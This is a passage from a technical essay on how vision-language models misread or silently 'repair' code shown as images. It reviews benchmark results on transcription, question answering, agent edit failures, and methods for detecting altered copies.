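| `usr_count`, after four uses of `user_count` | `user_count` | rewriting |
| `token = "q7Zr0lXv"` | nothing in particular | misreading |
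| `commit = "9f3c1e0b"` | nothing in particular | misreading |

A model should be most likely to alter standard loops and familiar library names, because it has seen the usual form thousands of times and a bug often differs from it by one or two characters. The usual form depends on the setting. The web header `Referer` is officially misspelled, so a model that knows a lot of code may well keep the misspelling in code and correct it in an essay.

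A bug should be easier for the model to repair if the code before it already indicates the correct version, as the function's name and argument do in `window_sum`. If only a later line shows that a value is wrong, the model would have to read that line in the image before writing the value.

Repeated names carry a different risk. By the time a model reaches the fifth use of a variable, its transcription already contains four correct ones, and the heads that Huangfu and colleagues studied can copy from text as well as from images. The model might then copy the name from its own output and erase a typo in the fifth use, which could be the bug the user wants to find. This requires no general knowledge of code, so it could happen even with a name that occurs in no other program.

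Random identifiers and hashes should rarely suffer from rewriting, but a model can still misread them. Suppose that, based on the image, each correct character is 20 times as likely as its closest look-alike, the model has no prior preference between the two, and errors are independent. A 40-character hash would then be transcribed correctly only 14% of the time. If each correct character were 200 times as likely, the figure would be 82%.

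Lee and colleagues provide some evidence from real documents. They asked models to find Amazon product codes such as B0CNSR37BD in 150 PDFs. Qwen3.5-4B reached an F1 score of 94%, while Qwen3-VL-4B reached 35%. The score also falls when a model overlooks a code, so it doesn't measure copying alone.

Some strings look random but are widely repeated. The SHA-256 hash of an empty file, which begins with `e3b0c442`, appears in a lot of public code. If a screenshot showed that hash with one digit changed, a model might well write the familiar version instead.

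Models can also miscopy long strings when the source is text, so a sharper screenshot would not prevent some copying errors. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) describes a text model that changed one capital P to a small p while copying a random key, but copied everything around it correctly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that ordinary training lowers the average error per token but doesn't guarantee that a long copy will be exact. It also argues that training models to be helpful and concise may encourage them to shorten or reorganise repetitive data.

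## Correct answers and failed edits built on altered copies

A model asked to summarise the `window_sum` function will probably write that it adds up the first `k` numbers in a list. That accurately describes the repaired copy, but it would also pass as a summary of the function in the image, because it describes what the author meant the function to do. The summary therefore doesn't reveal which version the model read. A coding agent, however, usually has to quote the lines it wants to replace, and the edit can fail if it quotes the repaired copy instead of the text in the file.

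### Answering questions about code images

Besides transcription, Shi and colleagues gave their seven models four ordinary programming tasks, with the code either as text or as images:

- Question answering: 200 multiple-choice questions about code from new repositories.
- Summarisation: documentation for 109 modules, which another language model compared with the existing documentation.
- Clone detection: 200 pairs of short programs, half of which do the same job with different code.
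- Completion: the next piece of code in each of 200 unfinished files.

For question answering and completion they also ran a no-context baseline, in which the model gets the task but none of the code that would otherwise be in the images. The baseline makes it possible to calculate how much of the benefit of seeing the code survives when the code is an image:

$$\text{benefit kept} = \frac{\text{image score} - \text{no-context score}}{\text{text score} - \text{no-context score}}$$

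The scores for question answering are percentages of correct answers, and the last column applies the formula to them:

| Model | No code | Text | Image, 1× | Image, 8× | Benefit kept at 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.8 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 79.5 | 117% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.9 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 117% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2 | 82.2 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.7 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 55% |
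| GPT-5 mini | 46.3 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 51.6 | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.6 | 84.0 | 58.1 | 49.8 | 11% |
| GLM-4.6V | 37.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 | 39.7 | 6% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered about nine more of 200 questions correctly from images of the code than from the text, though the images used one eighth as many tokens. Shrinking an image can't add information about the code, so more faithful reading can't explain the improvement. The two Gemini 3 models had the lowest text scores of the seven models, which left them the most room to improve.

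One possibility is that a different input leads to different reasoning. For example, Zhang and colleagues, who rendered the output of AI assistants' tools as images, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for a customer's total spending in March 2022. With the transactions as text, the model counted £10 of income as spending and answered £1,060. With them as an image, it left the income out and correctly answered £1,050.

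Without the code, the models still answered 37% to 48% of the questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Three programmers had checked each question and agreed that the code was needed to answer it. The no-code score was much higher on LongCodeQA, an older benchmark in the same format, where GPT-5.1 answered 81.5% of the questions correctly. Shi and colleagues attribute this to memorised training data and wrote new questions for that reason. A model that scores 70% from images may therefore have got many of those answers without relying on the images.

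Shi and colleagues report that models outside the Gemini 3 family copied code much worse at a ratio of 8× than at 4×. One of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still answered about 70% of the questions correctly at every ratio, so a model's accuracy on questions can stay steady while its copying gets worse.

### Do some tasks need an exact copy?

Shi and colleagues argue that summarisation and clone detection depend on the overall meaning of the code, so a model can do them well despite many token errors. This is plausible because a module's purpose usually shows in its function names, comments and structure, and confusing an l with a 1 in one place removes little of that. Their GPT-5 mini summaries scored 57.1 from text and 58.0 from images at 8×, where 50 means the judge rates the summary and the existing documentation equally.

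The summarisation scores may be too coarse to reveal misreadings. Across all seven models, they ranged only from 54.5 to 57.1 with text and from 51.2 to 58.4 with plain images. Summarisation and clone detection also lack a no-context baseline, since without the code there is nothing to summarise or compare.

The clone detection results are weaker evidence than they look. Shi and colleagues highlight that GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose by 42% with images, from 33.2 to 47.0. Its accuracy was 59.4% from text and 64.8% from images. Together, these scores imply that it recognised about 20 of the 100 equivalent pairs from text and 31 from images, with one or two false alarms in each case. The model therefore rarely answered "equivalent", though it did so somewhat more often with images. Answering "equivalent" every time would give a higher F1 score than either, 66.7.

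The average sample in this task has only about 125 text tokens, so at 8× it shrinks to about 16 visual tokens. GLM-4.6V still judged 75.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with 69.6% from the sharper images at 1×. It may have relied partly on cues such as the length and outline of the programs. Repeating the test with deliberately illegible images would show how accurate the model can be with such cues alone.

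Shi and colleagues also write that transcription quality "directly" predicts performance on the other tasks. Their evidence is a correlation across seven models, with the two Gemini 3 models doing well on both. The transcription test used different files from the other tasks, so no result shows whether a model misread a particular line but still answered a question about it correctly.

Their argument also applies better to random misreadings than to repairs. People often paste screenshots of code because the code is broken. When asked what `window_sum` returns, a model that has repaired the loop will give the wrong answer, even though it read every other character correctly.

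### When images are worse than no code

In the completion task, the model receives the unfinished file as text. Only related functions from elsewhere in the project, the five most similar ones that a search finds, are images. A model that can't read the images could in principle ignore them and score the same as without them. Qwen3-VL scored lower:

| Related code given as | Similarity, Python | Exact match, Python | Similarity, Java |
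|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.0 | 12.8% | 49.0 |
| Text | 49.7 | 21.6% | 50.7 |
| Images, 1× | 35.5 | 8.0% | 35.4 |
| Images, 2× | 35.7 | 9.2% | 38.7 |
| Images, 4× | 38.5 | 9.7% | 42.3 |
| Images, 8× | 41.1 | 12.8% | 45.9 |

The model performed worst with the sharpest images and improved as they became harder to read. At 8×, its exact-match rate in Python was the same as with no related code. Shi and colleagues suggest that the images interfere with the model's work and that blurring them reduces the interference.

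If that is right, partly legible code can be worse than illegible code, because the model builds on its misreadings. For example, it might call a function by a misread name when it would otherwise have written ordinary, correct code. But the images at 1× also use eight times as many tokens as those at 8×, and a long run of image tokens may distract the model whatever the images contain. Testing images of unrelated code at the same sizes would help separate the two explanations. If they lowered the score just as much, misreading would not be the main cause.

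Without the baseline, the 8× score would be misleading, because someone comparing only the image scores would conclude that Qwen3-VL handles compressed code better than sharp code. In question answering, where the model needs the code, its score fell from 58.1% at 1× to 49.8% at 8×.

For most of the other models, the related functions helped less as the images shrank. At 8×, GPT-5 mini's completion score was 43.3, close to its 42.6 without the related functions. The two Gemini 3 models again scored higher with images than with text at every ratio.

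### Images compared with shortened text

Developers can also save tokens by deleting the less relevant parts of the code. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with LongCodeOCR, the paper's tool for turning code into images. The main competitor, LongCodeZip, ranks the functions in a project by how much each one helps a language model predict the text relevant to the task, then keeps the most useful blocks that fit the token budget.

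The comparison covers four benchmarks. Text went to Qwen3-8B, and images went to Qwen3-VL-8B or Glyph, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to read long texts as images. Both methods reduced the code by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0.

| Benchmark | Measure | LongCodeZip | Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | Images, Glyph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Module Summarization | judge's preference | 50.4 | 87.3 | 72.7 |
| LongCodeQA, up to 128,000 tokens | accuracy | 67.6 | 70.5 | 64.4 |
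| Long Code Completion, one file | exact match | 10.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| RepoBench-P, several files | edit similarity | 39.5 | 50.2 | 60.7 |

The large gap in summarisation probably has little to do with images. Qwen3-8B scored only 47.6 with the complete, uncompressed text, so deleting code can't explain why it did so much worse than Qwen3-VL-8B. The two models may write different kinds of summary, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, may score one kind higher. Zhong and colleagues chose models from the same family to keep the comparison fair, but they didn't include the control it needed, which was Qwen3-VL-8B given the same code as text. Shi and colleagues used the same models for both formats and found differences of less than one point between text and images at 1×.

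On LongCodeQA, Qwen3-VL-8B leads by eight questions out of 281. LongCodeZip was ahead by four questions out of 47 with inputs of about 512,000 tokens, and the images were ahead by four out of 50 with a million tokens. Zhong and colleagues take this reversal to mean that images work better for very long inputs, but the two margins total only eight questions, which is weak evidence. They also used the older benchmark, most of which GPT-5.1 could answer without the code, and they don't report how their own models score without it.

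They interpret the overall results as a trade-off between coverage and fidelity. Deleting code reduces coverage, and a missing definition can make the right answer impossible to find. In one of their examples, LongCodeZip removed the definition of the class `SingleCellSelection`, and the model used `SelectCellCommand` instead. An image can include the definition, but the model may not read every symbol in it correctly.

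Single-file completion gives the clearest sign of lost symbols. Qwen3-VL-8B produced an exact match for one of the 48 longest files (2.08%), compared with about 13% of the shorter files. If the true rate had stayed at 13%, one exact match or fewer would occur about 1% of the time. Its edit similarity fell only to 38.4, so many of its completions were still roughly right. Glyph got seven of the same 48 files right, so file length can't be the only cause.

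Stronger compression also lowered edit similarity for image inputs on this benchmark. They scored 8.8 points higher than the shortened text at 1×, but only 1.5 points higher at 5×. On RepoBench-P, where the useful evidence is spread over several files, scores for image inputs stayed roughly the same at every compression level.

This evidence of misreading is indirect, because Zhong and colleagues did not ask the models to transcribe the images, and an inexact completion can also come from faulty reasoning. It is still sensible to think of the choice between deleting code and showing it as images as a trade-off. Deletion leaves every remaining character intact, so the model has correct names to copy, while images show the model the whole project but it may misread the names.

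### Edits that depend on an exact quotation

Coding agents provide the most direct measure of the harm caused by misreading. Many agents edit a file by sending a tool the text to replace, called the edit anchor, and the new text. If the anchor doesn't match the file character for character, the tool returns an error and changes nothing.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that the project's own tests then check. In one version the agents received all tool output as text, and in the other as images. They also ran 164 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. The table gives each result for text and then for images:

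| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that failed because the anchor was not found | 0.8% → 37.4% | 12.9% → 36.5% | 3.8% → 14.5% |
| Software issues solved | 66% → 57% | 66% → 56% | 65% → 65% |
| Word accuracy, pages from the software tasks | 100% → 96.3% | 96.8% → 95.4% | 99.9% → 99.0% |
| Critical-word accuracy, pages from assistants' tools | 100% → 92.7% | 100% → 97.3% | 100% → 99.6% |
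| Customer-service tasks solved | 50.4% → 48.3% | 44.5% → 43.6% | 87.2% → 85.9% |

(Critical words are those that contain a digit or certain symbols. Zhang and colleagues measured them on pages about banking, travel and office work, so that row says little about code.)

A word accuracy of 96.3% sounds high enough for most purposes, but an anchor has to be right in full. If Claude Haiku got each word right with that probability, independently of the others, an anchor of 12 words would fail

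$$1 - 0.963^{12} \approx 36\%$$

of the time, which is close to the measured 37.4%. The match is only rough, because word accuracy ignores indentation and an anchor must reproduce it.

GPT-5.4 mini's word accuracy fell by only 1.4 points with images, while its share of failed edits nearly tripled, so word accuracy is a poor guide to how often its edits fail. Perhaps the model skipped passages on a few pages when it had to repeat the text, which would lower its word accuracy without affecting its edits.

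Poor legibility is unlikely to explain most of these failures. The images used a monospaced font with more than 20 pixels of height per line, compared with just under 8 in the 1× test by Shi and colleagues. For example, the function name `_get_layout` lost its leading underscore, and the code `WUNA5K` in an airline record became `WUNASK`.

Some of the failed edits may have other causes. The images showed a number beside each line and wrapped long lines, so a model could have copied a line number into the anchor or added a line break that isn't in the file. Edits that rely on quoting the file also fail when agents read ordinary text. *CODESTRUCT* (2026), which gives agents a tool for editing code by its structure, describes frequent failures from mismatched spaces and formatting. Taking that tool away from GPT-5 mini lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points but raised its costs by 38.7%, because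 the agent needed more attempts.

Retries probably also explain why the share of solved issues fell much less than the share of successful edits. Kimi-K2.6 solved as many issues with images as with text, although one edit in seven failed. The other two models solved 9 or 10 fewer issues out of 100 with images. These losses are uncertain, since they are only about 1.4 times the standard error if the image and text runs are treated as independent samples. But both models got worse by a similar amount, and the failed edits are a likely reason.

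Liang and colleagues also tested repair agents on rendered code and report that using images largely preserved the agents' success rate, though results were unstable at high compression. Their agents edited files through shell commands instead of a dedicated editing tool. The agents received the code they opened as images, but search results and test output as text. Either difference could have made misreadings less harmful.

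The customer-service results are weaker evidence of tolerance for errors than they seem, because 114 of the 164 tasks were about telecoms, and all three models transcribed the sampled telecoms pages perfectly. The misreadings were in flight data from the other 50 tasks. If the whole drop in successes came from those 50, success rates there fell by about 3 to 7 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2 overall.

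### Loud and silent failures

A failed edit is inconvenient, but the agent learns that something is wrong. This happens because a program compares the agent's copy with the original. Other alterations never go through such a comparison. The table combines the two errors found by Zhang and colleagues with three invented ones, and the consequences are illustrations:

| Alteration | What happens next | Who notices? |
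|---|---|---|
| `_get_layout` becomes `get_layout` in an edit anchor | The tool finds no match and reports an error | the agent, at once |
| `WUNA5K` becomes `WUNASK` in a search | The database finds no such record | the agent, though it may tell the customer that the record doesn't exist |
| One use of `total` becomes `tota1` in code the user runs | Python stops with an error | the user, when that line runs |
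| `TIMEOUT = 30` becomes `TIMEOUT = 80` | The program waits longer | probably nobody |
| `range(k - 1)` becomes `range(k)` in a code review | The model reports no bug | nobody, until the function gives a wrong result |

Whether a misreading is noticed can depend on the task. For example, an agent might misread a buggy loop in `window_sum` as the correct `for i in range(k):`. If it tries to replace that line, the edit fails, and a closer look may reveal the bug. If it only reviews the function, it will approve the buggy code. If it edits the next line, `total += xs[i]`, the edit succeeds and the bug stays in the file.

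The edit failures in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues therefore reflect only misreadings in passages that the agents tried to change. If an agent misread a constant in one file and used it in new code elsewhere, that would not cause an edit failure. The benchmark's tests would catch the error only if they covered the affected behaviour. Zhang and colleagues warn that misread code and identifiers can lead to "confident wrong answers" without visible failure.

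An agent's response to a loud failure can also turn it into a silent one. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web pages, gives its agent typical instructions for handling a failed edit. The agent must view the lines again and copy them character for character. If the edit fails more than twice, it should rewrite the whole file or use `sed`, a command-line program for replacing text.

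These instructions are reasonable for an agent that reads text, as the ones in *WatchPoint* apparently do. For an agent that reads images, rewriting the file would remove the only check. The new file would contain every character the agent had misread or repaired, including in functions it had no reason to touch. If the agent uses `sed` and the search pattern doesn't match anything, `sed` normally leaves the file unchanged without reporting an error, so the agent may believe it has made the change.

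### Separating misreading from faulty reasoning

A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading it or from reasoning badly about it. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) developed a way to separate the two. Models answered counting questions about small diagrams, such as how many routes connect two corners of a network without passing through any point twice.

Liu had the model write down the structure of the drawing before answering, for example as a list of connected points. Liu compared this list with the true one, and also asked the same questions with the true list in place of the image. On the main set of questions, the primary model, Gemini 3.8 Flash with a low thinking setting, made 144 errors, 29 of them after a faulty transcription. But it also got those 29 questions wrong when given the true list, so it might have failed even if it had transcribed the drawing correctly.

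For a larger set of 921 questions, Liu therefore took one transcription of each image, made independently of any question, and worked out the answers from it. The model had read 378 of the 384 images exactly. The errors divided as follows:

| Source of the error | Questions |
|---|---|
| Computation alone | 389 |
| Reading alone | 1 |
| Both | 23 |

No question had a reading error and a computation error that cancelled each other out, so the misread images account for 24 questions. The other 897 questions were about drawings that the model had read exactly. Of the 413 wrong answers, 94% came from computation alone.

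That percentage depends heavily on the task. On larger networks, Liu let the model write programs to do the counting. Its programs solved 57 of 60 questions when it was given the exact list of connections, but only 6 of 60 when it had to read the image and write the program in one step. Reading was the main problem here. Of 101 wrong programs that Liu analysed from a related prompt, 53 gave the right answer for a network that the model had transcribed incorrectly.

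Rereading the same image helped less than reading a rotated copy. Liu had the model read 96 new large networks twice and settled disagreements with a close-up of the disputed points. The model transcribed 57 networks exactly when both images were upright and 86 when the second was rotated. Both upright readings missed the same 113 connections. If code images behave similarly, an agent that views the same image again after a failed edit may well repeat its mistake.

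Unlike code, a diagram of a random network is no more plausible with a line missing than with it present, so there is little reason for the model to replace what is drawn with what is likely. Questions about code may also need much less computation than counting routes. In the question-answering test by Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-VL got 16.0% wrong from text and 41.9% wrong from images at 1×. This suggests that about 62% of its errors with images came from the change of format.

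The same method would work for code, and scoring would be easier because a computer can run the transcription. Suppose an evaluator shows a model the image of `window_sum`, asks for a transcription, and then asks what `window_sum([4, 7, 1, 9], 3)` returns:

| Transcription | Result of running it | Model's answer | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(k - 1)` | 11 | 11 | none |
| `range(k - 1)` | 11 | 12 | reasoning |
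| `range(k)` | 12 | 12 | reading |
| `range(k)` | 12 | 15 | both |
| `range(k)` | 12 | 11 | both, but they cancel out |

From the answer alone, the second and third rows look the same, and so do the first and the last.

The evaluator would still need to check the transcription in every conversation, because a model may read the same image differently depending on the question. Liu compared the transcriptions in programs a model had written for different questions about the same drawing and found them identical for only 95 of 153 images. A model may also read the image differently when it answers without transcribing it first, so a faithful copy made on request would not prove that the earlier answer came from a faithful reading.

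## Catching and reducing alterations without the original text

Someone who pastes a screenshot usually has no reference text to check the copy against. They can still compare the copy with, for example, a second transcription, the model's own probabilities or the image itself. The table shows the result of each check on the three altered copies of `window_sum`. The results for the parser and the two tests are certain, and the others are probable results inferred from how the checks work.

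| Does the check expose the change? | Copy A, `xs[1]` | Copy B, `range(k)` | Copy C, `sum(window)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python parser | no | no | no |
| Test that expects the correct sum, 12 | yes | no | no |
| Test that expects the sum the user saw, 11 | yes | yes | yes |
| More readings by the same model | often | if the model is unsure | if the model is unsure |
| Reading by a different VLM | usually | not if it makes the same repair | usually |
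| Traditional OCR | not if it also reads `i` as `1` | very likely | very likely |
| Token probabilities | sometimes | rarely | rarely |
| Width of each line in the image | no | yes | yes |

### Checks on the copy alone

Some failures are obvious from the output. On a blank page from an 1881 journal, the model OvisOCR2 wrote a sentence about a quick brown fox 1,490 times. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (Van Strien, 2026) found that 19 of 26 models got stuck like this on at least one of 2,165 book pages. One check compresses the last 500 characters of the output and flags the page if they shrink to less than 30% of their size, because repetitive text compresses well. It caught 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. Another check flags pages in a batch that share the highest token count, a sign that they hit the output limit. It found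 all 768 such pages with no false alarms.

These checks catch only failures that a reader would notice anyway. Three other models, given a blank page, wrote the fox sentence once and stopped. They invented that text too, but a check for loops would miss it because it doesn't repeat.

A parser and a test suite examine the content more closely, but they check whether the code works, not whether it matches the image. All three copies of `window_sum` are valid Python, so a parser accepts them all. A linter, which looks for suspicious code, may flag copy A because its loop never uses `i`. Copy A also fails a test that expects 12, but it is the faithful copy, so someone who repeats the transcription until the test passes will discard it and keep a repaired one.

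The test becomes useful if it checks for the wrong result the user saw. If the user's program returned 11 and the copy returns 12, the copy can't be faithful. This works only when the user knows the inputs and the output.

Parsing and running the code also won't catch consistent misreadings. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, `eclf2` became `ec1f2`. If the name were correct elsewhere in the program, Python would stop with an error, but if the model misread it the same way every time, the program would run normally.

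### Reading the image again

A model that guesses at a character may guess differently the next time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, built a check on this idea for photographs of single words and short phrases. The model reads the original image and four versions that are slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. A program discards any answer that is too long for the size of the text and finds the most common answer $s^*$ among the $n$ that remain. It then calculates how many answers match $s^*$ exactly, and how far the answers are from it on average:

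$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} [y_k = s^*], \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} d(y_k, s^*)$$

Here $y_k$ is the answer for view $k$, and $d$ is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string. In the standard setting, the program accepts $s^*$ if at least three answers remain, $q$ is at least 0.5 and $\Delta$ is at most 0.4. Otherwise it passes the image to a person or another program. The five readings take about 4.5 times as long as one.

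The check removed nearly all extreme failures but missed most ordinary mistakes. On 3,000 word images, the small model LLaVA-Phi3 had a character error rate of 200% or more in 3.4% of its readings, but in only 0.03% of those the check accepted. The check accepted 89.5% of all readings. Of these, 76.7% were exactly right, compared with 13.2% of the rejected readings. The check accepted wrong readings for 20.9% of the images and rejected wrong readings for 9.1%, so it caught only about 30% of all wrong readings.

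Whether repetition exposes a repair depends on how strongly the model prefers it. In the toy calculation from earlier, a model that samples its output repaired the loop five times in seven. If the first copy contains the repair, the chance that at least one of four more copies keeps `k - 1` is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^4 \approx 74\%$$

For a model that makes the repair 98% of the time, the chance is only 8%. A majority vote would usually pick the repair in both cases, so a user should check every disagreement and ignore the vote. With sampling off, repeating a request on the same image should normally give the same copy, so Gong and colleagues shift the image.

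In the DAISY Consortium's test, comparing repeated transcriptions would have revealed Gemini's changes, which varied from run to run, but none of Marker's, which were always the same.

### Comparing different models

Two different models are less likely to make the same misreading than one model used twice. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, turned this into a measure of reliability, on the assumption that correct readings of a page resemble each other while wrong ones differ in many ways. The measure starts from the edit-distance similarity between copies. It then converts the similarities $s_j$ into probabilities and calculates their entropy:

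$$p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_m s_m}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Low entropy is supposed to mean that the copies agree, but the calculation in the paper's worked example gives slightly lower entropy when they differ. Three copies with similarities of 1.0, 0.86 and 1.0 to the first copy have an entropy of about 1.096, while three identical copies would have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.099. The software may calculate it differently, but anyone who wants to use the idea can take the average edit distance between copies instead.

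To test the measure, Zhang, Liang and colleagues had people score the transcriptions of 1,000 PDF pages from 0 to 1. They then used a second model in two ways. It either judged the first model's text against the page, or transcribed the page itself so that a program could compare the two texts. The table gives the F1 scores for sorting pages into quality bands, as ranges over three choices of second model:

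| Human score | Second model judges the text | Second model transcribes the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 70–72 | 57–71 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 18–23 | 40 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0–21 | 27–39 |
| 0.0–0.3 | 48–55 | 65–70 |
| Overall | 36–40 | 48–51 |

A second transcription was more informative than a second opinion, except on the best pages. (The 42% improvement in the paper's abstract is the largest of the three. The average is about 30%.)

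The exception matters because a page with one silent repair belongs in the top band. In a long file, copy B's repair would barely lower the similarity between two otherwise identical copies, so no sensible threshold would flag it. For code, a list of differences is much more useful than an agreement score.

The list will be empty if both models make the same repair. If each model independently repaired the loop five times in seven, both would repair it 51% of the time. They are probably not independent, because both have learned from similar public code and the name `window_sum` suggests the same correction to both. Agreement between VLMs is better evidence against inventions than against repairs, because inventions differed from model to model on the Uruguayan pages.

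### Comparing with traditional OCR

A traditional OCR program is a better second reader because it doesn't repair loops. Tesseract will probably transcribe the third line with `- 1`, or something garbled in its place, and either would differ from copy B. It is less helpful against copy A because Tesseract might produce the same text.

Tesseract's own errors cause false alarms. It made about two errors per page on FaithC4's clean English pages, which a person can check quickly. On the Uruguayan pages, it made so many that a list of the differences would be useless.

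Training a recogniser on similar material can change this a great deal. On printed Arabic books, *Reading or Guessing?* reports a median character error rate of 24.6% for Tesseract but 3.1% for Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on similar books. The best of the five VLMs had 10.5%. A small recogniser trained on monospaced code might work equally well alongside a VLM that reads screenshots.

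Traditional OCR can also take over the reading altogether. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 150 PDFs with Amazon product codes. Besides having VLMs extract the codes directly from the page images, they had OCR systems transcribe the pages and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 extract the codes from the text. The table shows nine of the 12 systems:

| Reads the page | Extracts the codes | F1 |
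|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.1% |
| docTR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | the same model | 93.8% |
| Tesseract | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Gemma4-E2B | the same model | 77.6% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | the same model | 68.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | the same model | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | the same model | 35.3% |

The median was 93.5% for the two-step systems and 68.6% for direct reading. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to separating reading from understanding. But the two-step systems also used a much stronger model to find the codes, while the small VLMs had to do both jobs. On clean pages Qwen3-VL-4B read about as accurately as Tesseract, so its 35% probably reflects codes it overlooked as well as ones it misread. Having Qwen3-VL-4B transcribe the pages and Claude extract the codes would have separated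 the two causes.

### Giving the model both the image and a transcript

One approach is to give a VLM both the image and an OCR transcript and let it resolve any conflicts between them. Mahfouz tested this on legal documents in *The Legal OCR Trust Gap* (ICML 2026). On 217 items from commercial contracts, adding a transcript raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 10.6 percentage points and that of InternVL3-8B by 30.4.

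Adding the transcript corrected more answers than it spoiled, but both models lost some correct ones. Of the 129 items that Qwen had answered correctly from the image alone, 11 became wrong once it had the transcript, while 34 of the 88 it had missed became right. For InternVL3, 5 of 66 correct answers became wrong and 71 of 151 wrong answers became right. A transcript therefore helps most when the model reads badly, and it can mislead a model that had read the page correctly.

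Mahfouz then changed three characters in numerical clauses of the transcript so that it contradicted the image. The gains were almost the same, at 10.1 and 29.5 points, and Mahfouz concludes that the models treat the altered transcript as authoritative. The similar gains alone don't establish this. If Mahfouz scored the answers against the original contracts, a model that repeated a false figure would have lost points, so the edits may have touched few of the scored passages. Measuring how often a model gives the altered figure when asked about it would test the conclusion more directly.

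On scanned forms, a clean transcript lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while the models ignored a scrambled one. This is a problem for code because copy B has no obvious fault, so a model that receives it along with the screenshot may well follow it. It is safer to compare the two texts with an ordinary program, which doesn't favor the more plausible one, and to settle the differences before a model starts on the task.

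### Token probabilities

Many models can output the probability of each token they generate, and checking these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. Gong and colleagues compared filtering by average log-probability with their repeated readings, at similar acceptance rates. For LLaVA-Phi3, the character error rate among accepted word images was 30.9% with log-probability filtering and 8.4% with repeated readings. For Gemma 3, log-probability filtering gave a rate of 7.6%, slightly worse than the 7.4% without any filter. GLM-OCR, a specialised model, had almost the same rate with either method.

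Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compared more ways to decide whether to reject a model's answer about text in an image. The table gives the share of correct decisions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the benchmark OCRBench v2, where a decision is correct if it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one:

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure | 41.8% |
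| Reject every answer | 58.2% |
| Ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 | 59.2% |
| Average token probability | 66.5% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 67.7% |
| Train a model to judge the answers | 76.8% |
| Train small classifiers on the model's internal state | 78.9% |

The second row is calculated from the first. The model almost never said "I don't know", so 41.8% is also its accuracy, and rejecting every answer would have been correct 58.2% of the time. Token probability and repeated sampling score only 8 to 10 points above that baseline. The classifiers do better but need labelled examples and access to the model's weights. Their score fell to between 54% and 67% on datasets they had not been trained on.

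An average is also a poor way to find a single altered token. Suppose a copy of `window_sum` has 40 tokens, and the model gives the closing bracket in copy B a probability of 71% and every other token 99.9%. The average, calculated as Yao and colleagues do it, is still

$$\left(0.71 \times 0.999^{39}\right)^{1/40} \approx 99\%$$

Looking for the least probable token would find the bracket. But in the same example the minus sign has a probability of at most 29%, so a faithful copy would look even more suspicious than the repair. Surprising text gets a low probability, and that includes bugs copied correctly. Token probabilities can help a person decide where to look, but a program that keeps the most probable copy will tend to choose altered copies over faithful ones.

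### Rendering the copy and comparing it with the image

Another approach is to render the copy as an image and compare it with the original. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-EDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, DocEDR, to do this for text and mathematical formulas. DocEDR receives the original image, the copy as text and a rendering of the copy. It judges whether the copy is correct, classifies any error and corrects it, and it can request a new rendering to check the correction.

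On 900 real transcriptions, about half of them wrong, DocEDR made the right decision 94.8% of the time. The table shows the percentage of errors that it and the untrained Qwen model missed:

| Type of error | Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | DocEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or extra content | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Wrong characters or symbols | 23.6% | 4.5% |
| Wrong structure or order | 42.8% | 8.7% |

Two other small VLMs, InternVL3.5-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, were right only 53% and 55% of the time, little better than chance. Asking an ordinary VLM whether a copy matches an image is therefore a weak check, even when the VLM is also given a rendering.

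The rendering mainly prevents false alarms. Formulas with different source text can look identical on the page, and without the rendering DocEDR wrongly rejected 8.9% of such copies instead of 4.8%. This problem is rare with code, where different text nearly always looks different, except for tabs and spaces. When DocEDR corrected copies automatically, it fixed 86% of the wrong ones but also changed 7% of the correct ones, so it is safer to use it only to flag errors.

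Zhao and colleagues did not test code, but some alterations would be easy to catch in code set in a monospaced font. Every character has the same width, so a program can calculate the number of columns in a line from its length in pixels and compare that with the transcription. The third line of `window_sum` is 26 columns wide in the image and 22 in copy B. This check would expose copies B and C without any model. It would miss copy A and any other change that keeps the length the same, such as 84600 to 86400.

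### Telling the model not to correct anything

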